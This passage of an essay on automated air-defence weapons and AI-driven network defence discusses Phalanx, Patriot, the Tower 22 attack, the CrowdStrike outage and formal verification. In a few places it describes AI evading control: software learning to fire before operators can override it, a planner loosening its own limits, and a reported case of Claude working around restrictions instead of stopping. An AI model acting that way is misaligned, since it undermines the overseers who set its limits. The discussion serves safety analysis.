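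Ammunition is the exception, because it limits each weapon more tightly. An interceptor that explodes on its target can make only one mistake, while a gun with a full magazine can make many. The total harm depends on how many interceptors people launch before they notice a fault. Ukraine made 100,000 in a year, so whoever controls the launchers has to limit how many are launched.

Human crews already make identification errors. Ukrainian interceptor crews sometimes shoot down their own side's drones because they have so little time to identify them, the radio expert Serhiy Beskrestnov says in 112.ua's *Why Ukraine's Anti-Drone Systems Sometimes Target Their Own UAVs*. He adds that crews often hesitate over unfamiliar aircraft because they fear destroying an expensive one of their own. This protects friendly drones but probably lets some Russian ones through.

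### Tower 22

On January 28, 2024, a drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia killed three American soldiers and wounded more than 70 people at Tower 22, a small base in Jordan. The next day, two unnamed officials said troops might have mistaken it for an American drone returning at the same time, and so made no effort to shoot it down (Baldor and Madhani, 2024, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*).

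The Army's final investigation gives a different account, according to a Washington Post article carried by Stars and Stripes (2025). The article is based on the investigation report, more than half of which the Army withheld. At 5:30 a.m. the night crew was watching an American drone finish its flight. A minute later an unknown object appeared on the radar screen, approaching from the south. The crew and the base's main camera stayed on the American drone, and nobody assessed the object. The attack came four minutes after the object appeared. Crew members told investigators that they had not seen the attacking drone on their screens, only two objects that they took for birds or thought were too far away to matter.

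The returning drone was therefore mostly a distraction. The radars couldn't help because they did not classify objects, and the crew did not check this one despite an intelligence warning about 90 minutes earlier. Exhaustion and poor training contributed. An enlisted leader was in charge instead of an officer, so the crew did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions.

The early report was also misleading about whether the drone could have been shot down, because Tower 22 had only electronic defenses. Four months earlier, the Army's Middle East command had refused the base's request for a system that could shoot drones down, because only one was available and troops in the United States needed it for training.

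The crew could have ordered everyone to take cover without being certain whose drone it was. Software could sound an alarm automatically for any approaching object that nobody had assessed. False alarms would disrupt sleep, and too many would lead soldiers to ignore the siren, but none would destroy a friendly aircraft. Better recognition would help an interceptor at such a base, but lives could have been saved that morning without it.

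### Two laser shots in Texas

In February 2026, American agencies twice fired a LOCUST, a counter-drone laser, near the Mexican border. US officials have confirmed that one of the shots hit a friendly aircraft, a small US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) drone that the military destroyed near Fort Hancock (Altman and Newdick, 2026, *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small*). A joint statement by the agencies called the target a "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace.

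The details of the earlier shot, near El Paso, are less certain. An unnamed official told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public, that CBP had fired at a suspected cartel drone that now appeared to be a metallic party balloon. Fox News' *US military shot down party balloon near El Paso* also cites an official who confirmed it was a balloon, but attributes the shot to the military. The Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that the laser hit nothing. The target was most likely a balloon, but it is unclear whether the laser hit it.

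None of these accounts says that software chose either target. A simple speed test might have ruled out the drifting balloon, if the crew had used one. The CBP drone is a harder case because it was a small drone, so even perfect recognition of its type would have left it a possible target. The military needed to know that another agency was flying there. Nearly everything in the air over Texas is harmless, so even a fairly accurate system could produce mostly false alarms, as in the false-alarm calculation for Patriot.

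### Limits that could replace the old ones

A time-out would make an interceptor harmless after a set period, or soon after it loses contact. A 1907 treaty has a similar rule for drifting naval mines, which must become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them. A 1996 protocol requires landmines scattered from a distance to destroy themselves within 30 days, and allows up to 10 percent to fail. As a backup, a part such as a battery must run down, leaving no more than one mine in a thousand working after 120 days. These figures are requirements rather than measured results, but they show that the drafters trusted a dying battery more than a self-destruct mechanism. Small electric interceptors already have that backup, because their batteries run down. A time-out also limits the area an interceptor could reach, which grows with the square of the time, so halving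 the time reduces the area to a quarter.

A geofence is a software boundary that the interceptor may not cross. It works only if the interceptor calculates its position correctly, and jamming can block satellite navigation. Whoever controls the software can also remove the geofence. In January 2025 the Chinese company DJI replaced the geofences that kept its consumer drones away from sensitive American sites with warnings that pilots can dismiss. C-RAM's no-fire sectors are better evidence for geofencing, but they protect only aircraft that the system has data on. The crew that shot down the CBP drone evidently didn't know whose it was.

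A target-class lock would restrict an interceptor to certain types of target, such as Shaheds. This should protect helicopters and light aircraft fairly well, but it fails when both sides fly drones of the same shape. American forces have used LUCAS, an attack drone modeled on the Shahed, against Iran. An interceptor restricted to Shahed-shaped targets could attack LUCAS too, so it would also need to know when and where friendly drones were flying.

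An interceptor's low speed limits which aircraft it can hit, regardless of its software. At 280 kilometers an hour it can't catch a cruising airliner or a fighter, though it could still hit a helicopter or an airliner coming in to land. This limit is weakening because Ukraine needs faster interceptors to catch Russia's jets, and every increase in speed raises the number of friendly aircraft an interceptor could reach.

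Recall means ordering an interceptor back before it strikes. Coyote Block 3NK demonstrated recovery after an interception in an Army test, according to Army Recognition. The test supports the claim that such a weapon can return, but it is much weaker evidence that an operator under attack would notice a mistake in time or that the order would get through jamming. Owners also have more reason to pay for recovery equipment on a Roadrunner, which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, than on a $2,500 Sting.

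Recalled interceptors also add to the traffic that crews must identify, because each one is another small drone flying toward the base. At Tower 22, a single returning drone held the crew's attention while another approached.

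## Whether an automated interceptor is an agent

A drone that flies out, finds a target and chases it seems to be pursuing a goal. Drexler's case for AI services depends on the claim that highly capable systems need not be agents with open-ended goals, so it matters whether automated weapons are already agents of some kind. Phalanx in automatic mode is a good test case because its rules are public and it fights for several seconds at a time without human help.

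### Autonomy without goals of one's own

In weapons policy, "autonomous" describes what a weapon does without further human action. The Pentagon's directive uses the word for weapons that select and engage targets on their own once switched on. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites UN guidance with a similar definition. The US Navy fact file describes Phalanx as "autonomously performing" its own search, tracking, engagement and kill assessment. None of these definitions requires the weapon to have goals of its own.

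Researchers in other fields often mean something much stronger by autonomy. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) defines it for its experiments as freedom from outside control, including the ability to generate one's own goals. In their standard AI textbook, quoted in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write that an agent "lacks autonomy" to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge rather than its own perception and learning. Phalanx relies on its designers for nearly everything, so it has little autonomy by Russell and Norvig's definition, even though the Pentagon classifies it as an autonomous weapon.

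A treaty based on the policy definition could cover a gun that applies three simple tests but miss an AI system that plans a whole campaign and leaves each shot to a person. Governments have more time to consider this. On November 21, 2026, the Review Conference in Geneva failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty, with the United States and Russia among those opposed. JURIST reports that the conference instead gave the expert group two more years to draft an instrument, which may or may not be binding.

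### Sensing and acting

Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through actuators, the parts that move or change something. Phalanx senses with two radars and acts with its motors and gun, so it is an agent by this definition. A thermostat is one too, so knowing that a system is an agent in this sense is little help in judging its safety.

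Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings proposed a narrower definition in the 1990s. *Active Inference* (2026) summarizes it as software that runs independently, communicates with people, reacts to what it perceives and takes goal-directed initiative. Phalanx runs independently and reacts to what it perceives. It communicates only through a control panel, and whether it takes initiative is disputed.

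Counting anything with a preferred state as an agent doesn't settle that dispute. *A Matter of Time* (2026) objects that flames and hurricanes also keep themselves stable, so the definition is too loose to distinguish agents from other things.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what a system will do. With the physical stance, one calculates from the system's parts. With the design stance, one works from what its designers built it to do. With the intentional stance, one assumes that the system has beliefs and desires and will act sensibly on them. Roughly, a system counts as an agent if the intentional stance is the most useful of the three.

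The usefulness requirement matters because anyone can invent a goal for anything. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) points out that one could say a broken thermostat that always chooses 20 degrees has the goal of choosing 20 degrees, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. Neither goal helps anyone predict anything new.

For Phalanx, the intentional stance gives a fair first guess. Someone who assumes that the gun "wants" to protect the ship and "believes" a missile is coming will correctly expect it to fire. But if a friendly jet flies toward the ship with a working transponder, a defender who wanted to protect the ship from enemies would hold fire, while the gun may shoot because it doesn't read IFF replies. Saying that the gun only "wants" to stop fast objects that are closing on the ship would correct the prediction, but it just restates the gun's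 threat rules. The design stance predicts both the successes and the mistakes, so Phalanx is at most a marginal agent on Dennett's test.

Researchers have also tried to measure goal-directedness, but *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that these measures can only test a system against a particular proposed goal. Phalanx would probably score high for keeping its bullets on a target and lower for protecting the fleet, since the Phalanx on USS Jarrett once hit the battleship Missouri.

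### How the gun corrects its own fire

Phalanx comes closest to pursuing a goal while it is shooting, because it tracks its own bullets and uses the results of earlier shots to correct its aim. Engineers call this closed-loop spotting. A simpler gun predicts where the target will be, aims there and fires. If the wind shifts or the mount is slightly out of line, it keeps missing in the same direction until someone corrects it.

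A simplified model shows how it works. Let e be the distance by which the bullets miss, and suppose that each correction removes a fraction g of it. The next miss is then

e_next = (1 − g) × e.

If g is one half, a miss of 8 meters shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. The program can make these corrections without identifying whether wind or a crooked mount caused the error.

According to NavWeaps, the third bullet is usually on target. Good initial aim probably explains this, because there is almost no time for feedback to correct the aim. At 75 rounds a second, the third bullet leaves less than three hundredths of a second after the first, which has by then flown only about 30 meters. The corrections matter more during the rest of the burst.

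Norbert Wiener's wartime work on aiming anti-aircraft guns strongly influenced cybernetics, the study of control through feedback. In that tradition, an agent is a system that adapts its behavior to achieve an objective. Phalanx meets this definition while it fires, because it adjusts its aim to bring the miss distance to zero. NavWeaps lists a maximum burst of 1,000 rounds, so this control lasts at most about 13 seconds per burst.

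Feedback may not be enough for agency. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) gives a thermostat partial credit for sensing the effect of its own switching, but places it below the minimum for an agent. A thermostat compares the temperature with a setting and never assesses whether the difference matters. Phalanx does slightly more because it ranks threats, but it does so by rules that people wrote.

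### The causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their policy, or decision rule, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. An experiment could in principle check whether a system meets this definition. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

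Their main example is a mouse on an icy floor. It can go left or right, and it ends up where it meant to go 75 percent of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and going left with probability 0.30. Now make the floor so slippery that the mouse ends up on the wrong side 75 percent of the time. The two figures swap, and a mouse with time to learn this will start going left.

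The experimenter then checks whether the mouse changed its choice in order to get the cheese. If the choice no longer affected where the mouse ended up, moving the cheese would give it no reason to choose differently. A system that still changed its choice when the cheese moved would be responding to the cheese without using the choice to get it.

A thermostat fails the test because it would keep turning on the attached device in a cold room even if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. Its designers, however, would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is an agent only when taken together with the process that created it.

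Phalanx gets much the same verdict. Suppose someone reversed the wiring of the motors that turn the gun, so that a command to go left moved it right. Each correction would now add to the error:

e_next = (1 + g) × e.

The 8-meter miss would grow to 12, 18 and 27 meters, and nothing in this simple loop would reverse the rule. The loop can compensate for a crosswind because its designers expected that kind of error.

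On a more generous description of the gun, each round is a separate decision and the current aim correction is the rule behind it, so the rule does adapt to the wind. But it fails the further check, because if the mount jammed and aiming no longer affected the bullets, the simple loop would keep ordering corrections for as long as the radar reported a miss.

The designers' adaptation is much easier to find. Exocet missiles hit several British ships in the Falklands War of 1982, and in November 1983 the US Navy put a Phalanx on a retired destroyer, the Stoddard. NavWeaps describes a year of tests against all kinds of targets, some with live warheads. These and later tests led to new versions, including one with software for missiles that dive or turn hard. The missiles had changed what a burst could achieve, and people changed the gun's rules in response. Phalanx together with its engineers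 is clearly an agent by this definition, though it takes years to adapt.

Abel and colleagues argue that whether a system is an agent always depends on how the observer draws its boundary, identifies the source of its actions, and decides which goals are meaningful and which changes count as adaptation. Kenton and colleagues likewise accept that their results depend on which variables a model includes. "Is it an agent?" is therefore a poor question by itself. But once the boundary is drawn around the gun as sailors use it, the changes it can handle without an engineer are a matter of fact.

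### Patriot and searching drones

Patriot predicts farther ahead than Phalanx and controls missiles that fly for much longer, but its software adapts no better. At Dhahran the computer couldn't correct its own timing error, so people had to replace the program. Most of the agency in a Patriot battery belongs to its human crew, who can adapt within minutes, as two crews did in 2003 when they stopped trusting their screens.

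An interceptor drone with learned recognition looks more like an agent because nobody wrote its recognition rule by hand. But Kenton and colleagues would attribute most of the agency to the training process. On their definition, a policy that stays frozen after training generally isn't an agent, because it can't adapt when its actions start to have different effects. If the enemy fields a drone with a new shape, developers have to collect pictures of it and retrain the network. In flight, the interceptor keeps the target centered in the camera frame through a feedback loop much like the gun's.

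An interceptor that planned its own search would be a harder case. If it measured that a headwind had cut its range, compared several routes and chose one that still covered the area, it would have changed its plan because the effects of its actions had changed, as the causal definition requires. No public account describes an air-to-air interceptor doing this in combat, so the last column of the table is partly hypothetical.

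| Definition | Phalanx, automatic | Patriot, automatic | Interceptor that plans its search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senses and acts | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Intentional stance | Marginal; its rules predict it better | Marginal, for the same reason | Agent if its routes are easier to predict from its goal |
| Causal, machine alone | Not an agent | Not an agent | Agent for the changes it can plan around |
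| Causal, with its developers | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| "Autonomous" in US policy | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it also selects and attacks targets |

### What the gun lacks

The agents that worry AI safety researchers do much more than correct their aim. Kenton and colleagues cite a list by Ngo, the critic of Drexler's services model, that includes self-awareness, planning and flexibility. Phalanx lacks nearly everything that would make an agent of that kind dangerous:

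- It doesn't plan beyond the current raid.
- It doesn't learn in use, as far as public descriptions show. A correction improves the aim of one burst and leaves the threat rules as they were.
- It has no model of its own shutdown, so it can't act to prevent one.
- It can't gain resources. Sailors load the ammunition, and the ship supplies electricity and cooling water.
- It can't widen its task. It can search, track, turn, fire and stop, and only people can change its speed limits or its program.

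The missing model of shutdown is the least obvious of these. Kenton and colleagues analyze an agent whose decisions a human may override, and find that it would generally do worse if it ignored how the override works. Fire-control software trained to maximize shootdowns while operators often interrupted long bursts might learn to fire earlier, before anyone could interfere, even if no one had instructed it to resist control. Phalanx's operators can override it too, but its rules stay the same however often they do.

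### Strong defense without worrying agency

Someone who shares Drexler's hope could rightly conclude that these weapons provide a strong defense without the kind of agency that worries safety researchers. Phalanx and Patriot can stop missiles without seeking resources or protecting themselves from their operators.

But the weapons stayed effective partly because people adapted them. The Stoddard tests and the upgrades that followed took years, and the corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran a day late. Leaving adaptation to engineers works only if they can keep up with changing threats. If they can't, a defense's owners will be tempted to let the machine revise its own rules, and the evidence from Phalanx would not apply to such a machine.

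A weapon can be dangerous without being an agent. The Patriots that killed three allied airmen had no goals of their own. The airmen died because the systems applied simple rules to wrong information. This differs from the failure that safety researchers worry about, in which a capable system pursues the wrong goal.

### Goal-directedness in degrees

Goal-directedness may come in degrees and grow as a task needs more search and planning, which is a less comforting conclusion. Several recent frameworks support the claim that it comes in degrees. One scale reproduced in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) rates a system's purpose from 0, for purely reactive behavior, to 4, for self-directed agency across different settings. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades agents separately on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. On a rough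 reading, Phalanx has high autonomy during an engagement, is effective only at short range, and has very low goal complexity and generality.

Planning is also likely to make an interceptor more goal-directed. Phalanx's designers could write down what to do with each kind of contact. But an interceptor that chose among four directions every ten seconds for ten minutes would have 4⁶⁰ possible routes, or about 10³⁶. Designers couldn't write rules for all of them, so they would give the software a way to score routes and let it search for a good one. They would know the goal they had set but not every way the software might reach it. For example, a planner rewarded only for shootdowns might take a route over a crowded airport because nobody had included airliners in the score.

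More planning doesn't by itself produce an agent that seeks power. A chess program can search millions of positions, but it has no way to resist being switched off because it considers only chess moves. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's separate grades allow for a system that plans very well toward one goal but has almost no generality. An interceptor that planned only its own flight would be similarly limited. It would come closer to seeking power if its plans could include requesting more launchers, redirecting other units' radars or changing its own no-fire sectors, because the software could then find that loosening a limit improved its score.

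## Why defense against missiles is easier to bound than defense against AI

Phalanx-style limits are harder to put on software for several reasons. One is that a program defending a computer network already works among the controls that set its limits, because its permissions and records are data on the kind of machines it protects. An interceptor could loosen its own limits only if someone connected its planner to the controls that set them. Another reason is that the software's attacker may be a person, an ordinary malicious program or a capable AI that changes its methods as it goes.

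### Six differences between missiles and hostile programs

| Property | Missile | Hostile program |
|---|---|---|
| How the threat shows itself | It reflects radar pulses | It leaves traces in records that it may be able to alter |
| How fast it arrives | It has to cross a distance at limited speed | It crosses a network in a fraction of a second, or waits for months |
| Whether it looks unlike ordinary activity | Often, by its path and speed | Often not, especially with valid credentials |
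| How far a defensive act reaches | As far as the weapon can fly | As far as the defender's connections and permissions extend |
| How fast the attacker adapts | Months to years | Minutes to days |
| Whether the defender can undo the act | No, once the weapon hits | Often, though the consequences may remain |

A missile is a physical object, and a ship detects it with its own radar, which the missile does not control. Defenders detect a hostile program mainly through the records that computers keep of their own activity, and a program that controls a computer may be able to change those records.

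A missile's limited speed gives a crew time to respond, about 96 seconds for the sea-skimming missile in the earlier example. Data in an optical fiber travels at roughly 200,000 kilometers a second, so it can reach the far side of the world in a tenth of a second, a trip that would take the missile more than 18 hours. Distance therefore gives a network's defenders almost no warning.

Copying makes the problem worse. If each infected machine in a hospital infects one other every minute, the number doubles each minute and passes 4,000 after 12 minutes. To stop the spread, the defense has to isolate machines so quickly that each infects fewer than one other on average. If a machine infects β others a minute, the average time available is

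1 / β minutes.

This is the hospital's equivalent of the radar-horizon formula, except that the attacker chooses β. The attacker can also choose a very small β and stay hidden for months, so the defenders have plenty of time to act but little sign that they need to.

Hostile activity on a network can look exactly like ordinary work. Backup software reads large numbers of files and writes encrypted copies, and so does ransomware, which criminals use to lock an organization out of its own data. The two differ in who holds the key, which the file activity doesn't show. An intruder who logs in with a nurse's password is also hard to distinguish from the nurse.

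A defensive program has no physical limit like the range of a Phalanx bullet, so one mistaken command can affect machines on several continents.

Attackers can also practice more cheaply. A thousand Shahed drones at $30,000 each cost $30 million, and the defender can learn from every attack. Someone with a copy of a defensive program can test attacks on it in private for almost nothing. If each version of an attack has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 versions works is

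1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

A capable AI could write and test those versions much faster than a person could.

The last property favors software, because an engineer can reconnect a wrongly disconnected computer in seconds, while nobody can undo a missile strike on an airliner. Operators can therefore tolerate more mistakes from a defensive service than from a Patriot battery, provided each mistake does little harm and someone notices it soon.

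### A Phalanx-style rule for a hospital network

Imagine an AI service that protects a hospital with 4,000 networked machines. It can do only one thing, which is to cut a suspect machine off from the network. Here is an invented rule for it, with invented numbers:

- IF a machine has contacted more than 20 others in the past minute that it does not usually contact,
- AND it has an account that can reach patient records,
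- AND it is changing more than 50 files a minute,
- AND it is not on a list of protected equipment, such as ventilators,
- THEN disconnect it for 15 minutes and alert the engineer on duty,
- BUT disconnect no more than five machines in an hour.

The first three conditions are modeled on Phalanx's tests of whether a contact is approaching, could hit the ship and is moving at a threatening speed. The protected list corresponds to the stops that keep the gun from firing into the ship, and the cap of five corresponds to the limited ammunition in the magazine.

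A missile is "closing" when its distance to the ship is shrinking, but a network has no comparable distance. The hospital could count the logins between a suspect machine and the patient records, but one stolen administrator's password may reduce that count to one. The hospital could instead treat contact with unfamiliar machines as a sign of approach, but an intruder can avoid this by using only the connections that a machine normally makes.

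Whether a missile could hit a ship depends on the missile's speed and how sharply it can turn, which engineers can estimate. What a program can reach depends on which accounts it can use and which software flaws it can exploit. A hospital doesn't know about some of those flaws, so a service defending it can't calculate everything a program could reach.

The speed test loses even more of its value when applied to AI. An anti-ship missile has to fly fast enough to stay in the air and reach its target before the defenders react. A program that copies ten files an hour never reaches the rule's minimum rate, but it copies 21,600 files in 90 days. The rule could also wrongly flag a server that installs software updates overnight, since the server may contact hundreds of machines and change thousands of files.

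Adding an identity check like IFF wouldn't solve this, because an intruder with stolen credentials would give the correct reply.

Phalanx stops firing when its target breaks up or disappears from the radar. A disconnected computer that goes quiet may be clean, or the hostile program may only be temporarily inactive, and copies may be running elsewhere. The service could reconnect an infected machine when the 15 minutes end, but if it waited for proof that the machine was clean, it might never reconnect it.

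An attacker who wanted to disrupt the hospital could make healthy machines look suspicious so that the service disconnects them. The cap on disconnections limits that damage to five machines an hour. But like a missile battery's magazine, the cap also limits how much of a real attack the service can stop. If an infection starts on one machine and doubles every minute, eight machines have it after three minutes, which is already more than the service can disconnect in an hour.

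Even a very accurate rule would make frequent mistakes at this scale. Checking 4,000 machines every minute means 5.76 million checks a day. If one check in a million wrongly flags a harmless machine, the service will disconnect about six harmless machines a day, or five if the errors all fall within an hour and reach the cap. With one real attack a year, that is about 2,100 false alarms per attack, a much worse ratio than Patriot's two mistakes in eleven engagements.

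The harm from wrongly disconnecting a computer depends on what it is being used for. Disconnecting one in an empty office does almost no harm, but disconnecting one that shows test results during an operation could hurt a patient. The network data may look the same in both cases. The protected list reduces this danger for equipment that someone remembered to include, but an intruder can hide on that equipment.

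### The CrowdStrike failure

A defensive program can do enormous harm without misjudging any threat. The security company CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a program that monitors customers' computers for attacks. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, the company released a routine update to gather data on possible new attack techniques, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The update crashed Windows computers around the world.

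Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the outage affected 8.5 million machines. That was less than one percent of all Windows machines, but many of the affected machines belonged to organizations that run critical services. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* lists hospitals and airlines among those disrupted. In Britain, the outage took down a records system used by more than half of family doctors' practices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

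The error itself was small. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that Falcon compares activity on a computer with patterns that the company sends out in files. In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a type of pattern with 21 fields, but the code on customers' machines supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nothing went wrong at first because every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st field, which matches anything, so the program didn't have to read a value. One of the July patterns did require a 21st value, and when the program tried to read it, it went past the end of its list and crashed.

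Several checks had missed the mismatch. The company's 12 automated test cases all used the wildcard. A separate program checked each new file before release, but it was also written on the assumption that the code would supply 21 values. The program and the files it checked therefore had a common source of error, as did the two Patriot batteries that misidentified the F/A-18.

CrowdStrike's Falcon had also passed Microsoft's certification tests. Those tests used the pattern files that existed at the time, and CrowdStrike could send new ones, which it classed as configuration data, without changing the certified code. A new file still crashed customers' computers, much as changing a Patriot battery's settings can change its behavior while its software stays the same.

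The crash was so damaging because part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can bring down the whole computer. That part starts early so that it can block hostile programs before they run. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted, so CrowdStrike couldn't fix all of them by sending a corrected file. The workaround GeekWire describes was to start a machine in safe mode, a minimal version of Windows, and delete the faulty file.

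Spending 15 minutes on each of 8.5 million machines would take technicians more than two million hours, or about a thousand years of full-time work. CrowdStrike reported that about 99 percent of its Windows installations were back online by July 29, which is roughly the normal level. The action was therefore reversible in principle, but some customers could not reverse it before it had closed clinics or grounded flights.

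No attacker was involved, and Falcon hadn't exceeded its permissions. A gun soon runs out of ammunition, but CrowdStrike had no similar limit, because it could send the same file to one machine or to millions. It has since begun to release such updates in stages, watching each group of machines before moving to a larger one. If the first group had contained one percent of the affected machines, the fault would have hit 85,000 instead of 8.5 million.

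A staged release with three one-hour pauses leaves the last machines unprotected for three hours, while the infection in the hospital example needs only 12 minutes. That delay would have been acceptable in July 2024, because the update was routine. During a fast attack, a company would be under strong pressure to skip the stages and send an almost untested change to every customer at once.

### Limits that software makes possible

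People who want to limit a software defender can also restrict its permissions very finely, which Patriot's designers could not do. The hospital service could have no direct control over the network and send its requests to a small separate program, which would refuse more than five requests in an hour and any request to disconnect a ventilator. This program would work like the fire-inhibit key on an Aegis ship, except that it could block particular actions and allow the rest.

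The gate has to be out of the service's reach, because a capable AI may look for another way to finish its task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions by Claude, the company's AI model. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping, with minimal real-world impact. Phalanx is not an agent and can't search for a way past its own stops.

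Another advantage of network defense is that it can be tested in isolation. Engineers can copy a hospital's network into a simulation and attack it thousands of times without endangering a patient, while the Navy's live tests of Phalanx used a retired ship and took a year. However, the simulation must actually be isolated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) found that a misconfiguration had connected supposedly offline tests to the internet. A simulation also includes only the attacks and ordinary behavior that its designers thought of.

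Logs could settle disputes like the one over what the Patriot crews saw in 2003, when none of the battalion's recorders worked. A computer can record every input and action of a defensive service with little overhead. If it sends the records immediately to a separate machine that allows additions but not deletions, an intruder or a faulty service can't easily erase them. Although logs don't stop the first mistake, people can use them to keep it from happening again.

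Engineers can also keep an earlier version of a program and roll back to it when a change goes wrong. Rollback works best when the machine can still run and receive instructions. The CrowdStrike failure is a good argument for keeping the rollback mechanism separate from the program it restores.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

The most impressive of these tools is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. This used to take experts years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and the company Theorem showed that Claude can now do much of the work. Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use) and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

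The project began with fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the researchers turned 239 such tests into statements about all inputs under 64 megabytes. There are more than 2⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ such inputs, so testing could not cover them all. Claude wrote proofs that each test program would exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check, and a separate program, the proof checker Rocq, checked the proofs. The work took a few weeks.

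This is directly relevant to the CrowdStrike failure, because reading past the end of a list is a memory error. An attempt to prove that Falcon could safely handle any pattern file would have exposed the missing 21st value, possibly five months before the crash. The proofs for the 123 libraries cover ordinary programs, not Windows kernel code, so the same method would need more work to apply there.

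The proofs leave out a good deal:

- They cover the parts of each library that the test programs use, and don't show that the rest has no bugs.
- They cover crashes and similar errors. A program can run perfectly and still give a wrong answer.
- They assume one task running at a time, a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of the Linux operating system and a RISC-V processor.

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic as noting that most people run these libraries on other kinds of processor. Leip's team has proved a similar kind of result for the x86 processors in most PCs. But the proof assumes a specific processor and no interference from outside the program. An intruder who already controlled the computer would break the second assumption.

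*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes AI-written proofs about the code behind the messaging app Signal that cover more than crashes. The proofs show, for example, that parties to a conversation can authenticate each other and that stealing today's keys won't reveal earlier messages. They run to about 6.5 million lines and depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which define the properties and model the processor. At a hundred lines an hour, a person would need 260 hours to read those 26,000 lines and 65,000 hours to read the full proof.

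Engineers could prove that the hospital's gate never disconnects more than five machines in an hour or any machine on the protected list. They couldn't prove that it disconnects only infected machines, because infection isn't a property of the data the rule reads. The same limit applied to Patriot in 2003. A proof that its firing software would stay inside the engagement envelope could have been correct without preventing it from shooting down two friendly aircraft.

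### The dispute over proof as a defense

An AI that writes proofs is a narrow defensive AI, and probably the best current example of what Drexler had in mind. It works before an attack and needs no authority over anyone's machines. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that it doesn't matter if an AI invents nonsense, because the proof checker will reject an invalid proof and make the AI try again. The checker is small and has itself been verified.

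Proof checking partly answers Ngo's objection that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one. People can use an AI's proof without knowing what the AI wants or how it reasons, because a much simpler program checks the proof. But nobody has an equally simple way to check, within seconds, an AI's judgment that a machine is infected.

Supporters also think proof could relieve the time pressure that leads people to automate defenses. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that security may come to depend on proving that flaws are absent rather than racing to repair them. Galois specializes in formal methods and has a commercial interest in this view, but the logic is sound for flaws in code. A proof protects software much as a stronger hull protects a ship. Unlike a faster gun, it doesn't have to identify the attacker, so it can't mistake a friend for an enemy.

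Critics mostly accept that the proofs are valuable but object to what people conclude from them. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) argues that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties proved. A person can easily check a bug report, but a proof makes a claim about every case, so one mistake in a definition, in the model of the machine or in the checker can invalidate it. Keles adds that earlier verified systems still had bugs after years of expert review, and that AI now produces too many proofs for anyone to review that way. Some people worry that a model could exploit a flaw in the checker, which would weaken Kleppmann's argument.

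In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) say the difficulty lies in the specification, the exact statement of what a program should do. They describe an engineer at Anthropic who had a model formalize some of the company's code and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They call this excellent for finding bugs, but say it doesn't yet show that the code is correct. Writing proofs now takes little effort, so the hard part is choosing the right assumptions and properties.

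People also disagree about whether proofs can cover more than code. A contributor to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a discussion on LessWrong, is hopeful because scientists in several fields are writing their basic theories in the language of proof checkers. That would help with reasoning about physical systems, but someone would still have to measure the particular system.

Proof-writing AI isn't purely defensive either. A failed proof often points to a bug, and whoever sees the bug first can fix or exploit it. Anthropic writes that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs. Whether a failed proof is used for defense or attack depends on who receives it, just as an S-400 missile's use depends on the coordinates its crew enters.

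A proof also does little against an intruder who uses the system as its designers intended. If someone logs in with a nurse's password and copies records that the nurse may read, the software can meet its specification during the theft. Hospitals would still need a system that monitors for odd behavior and can act on it, and that system would have all the difficulties of the 15-minute rule.
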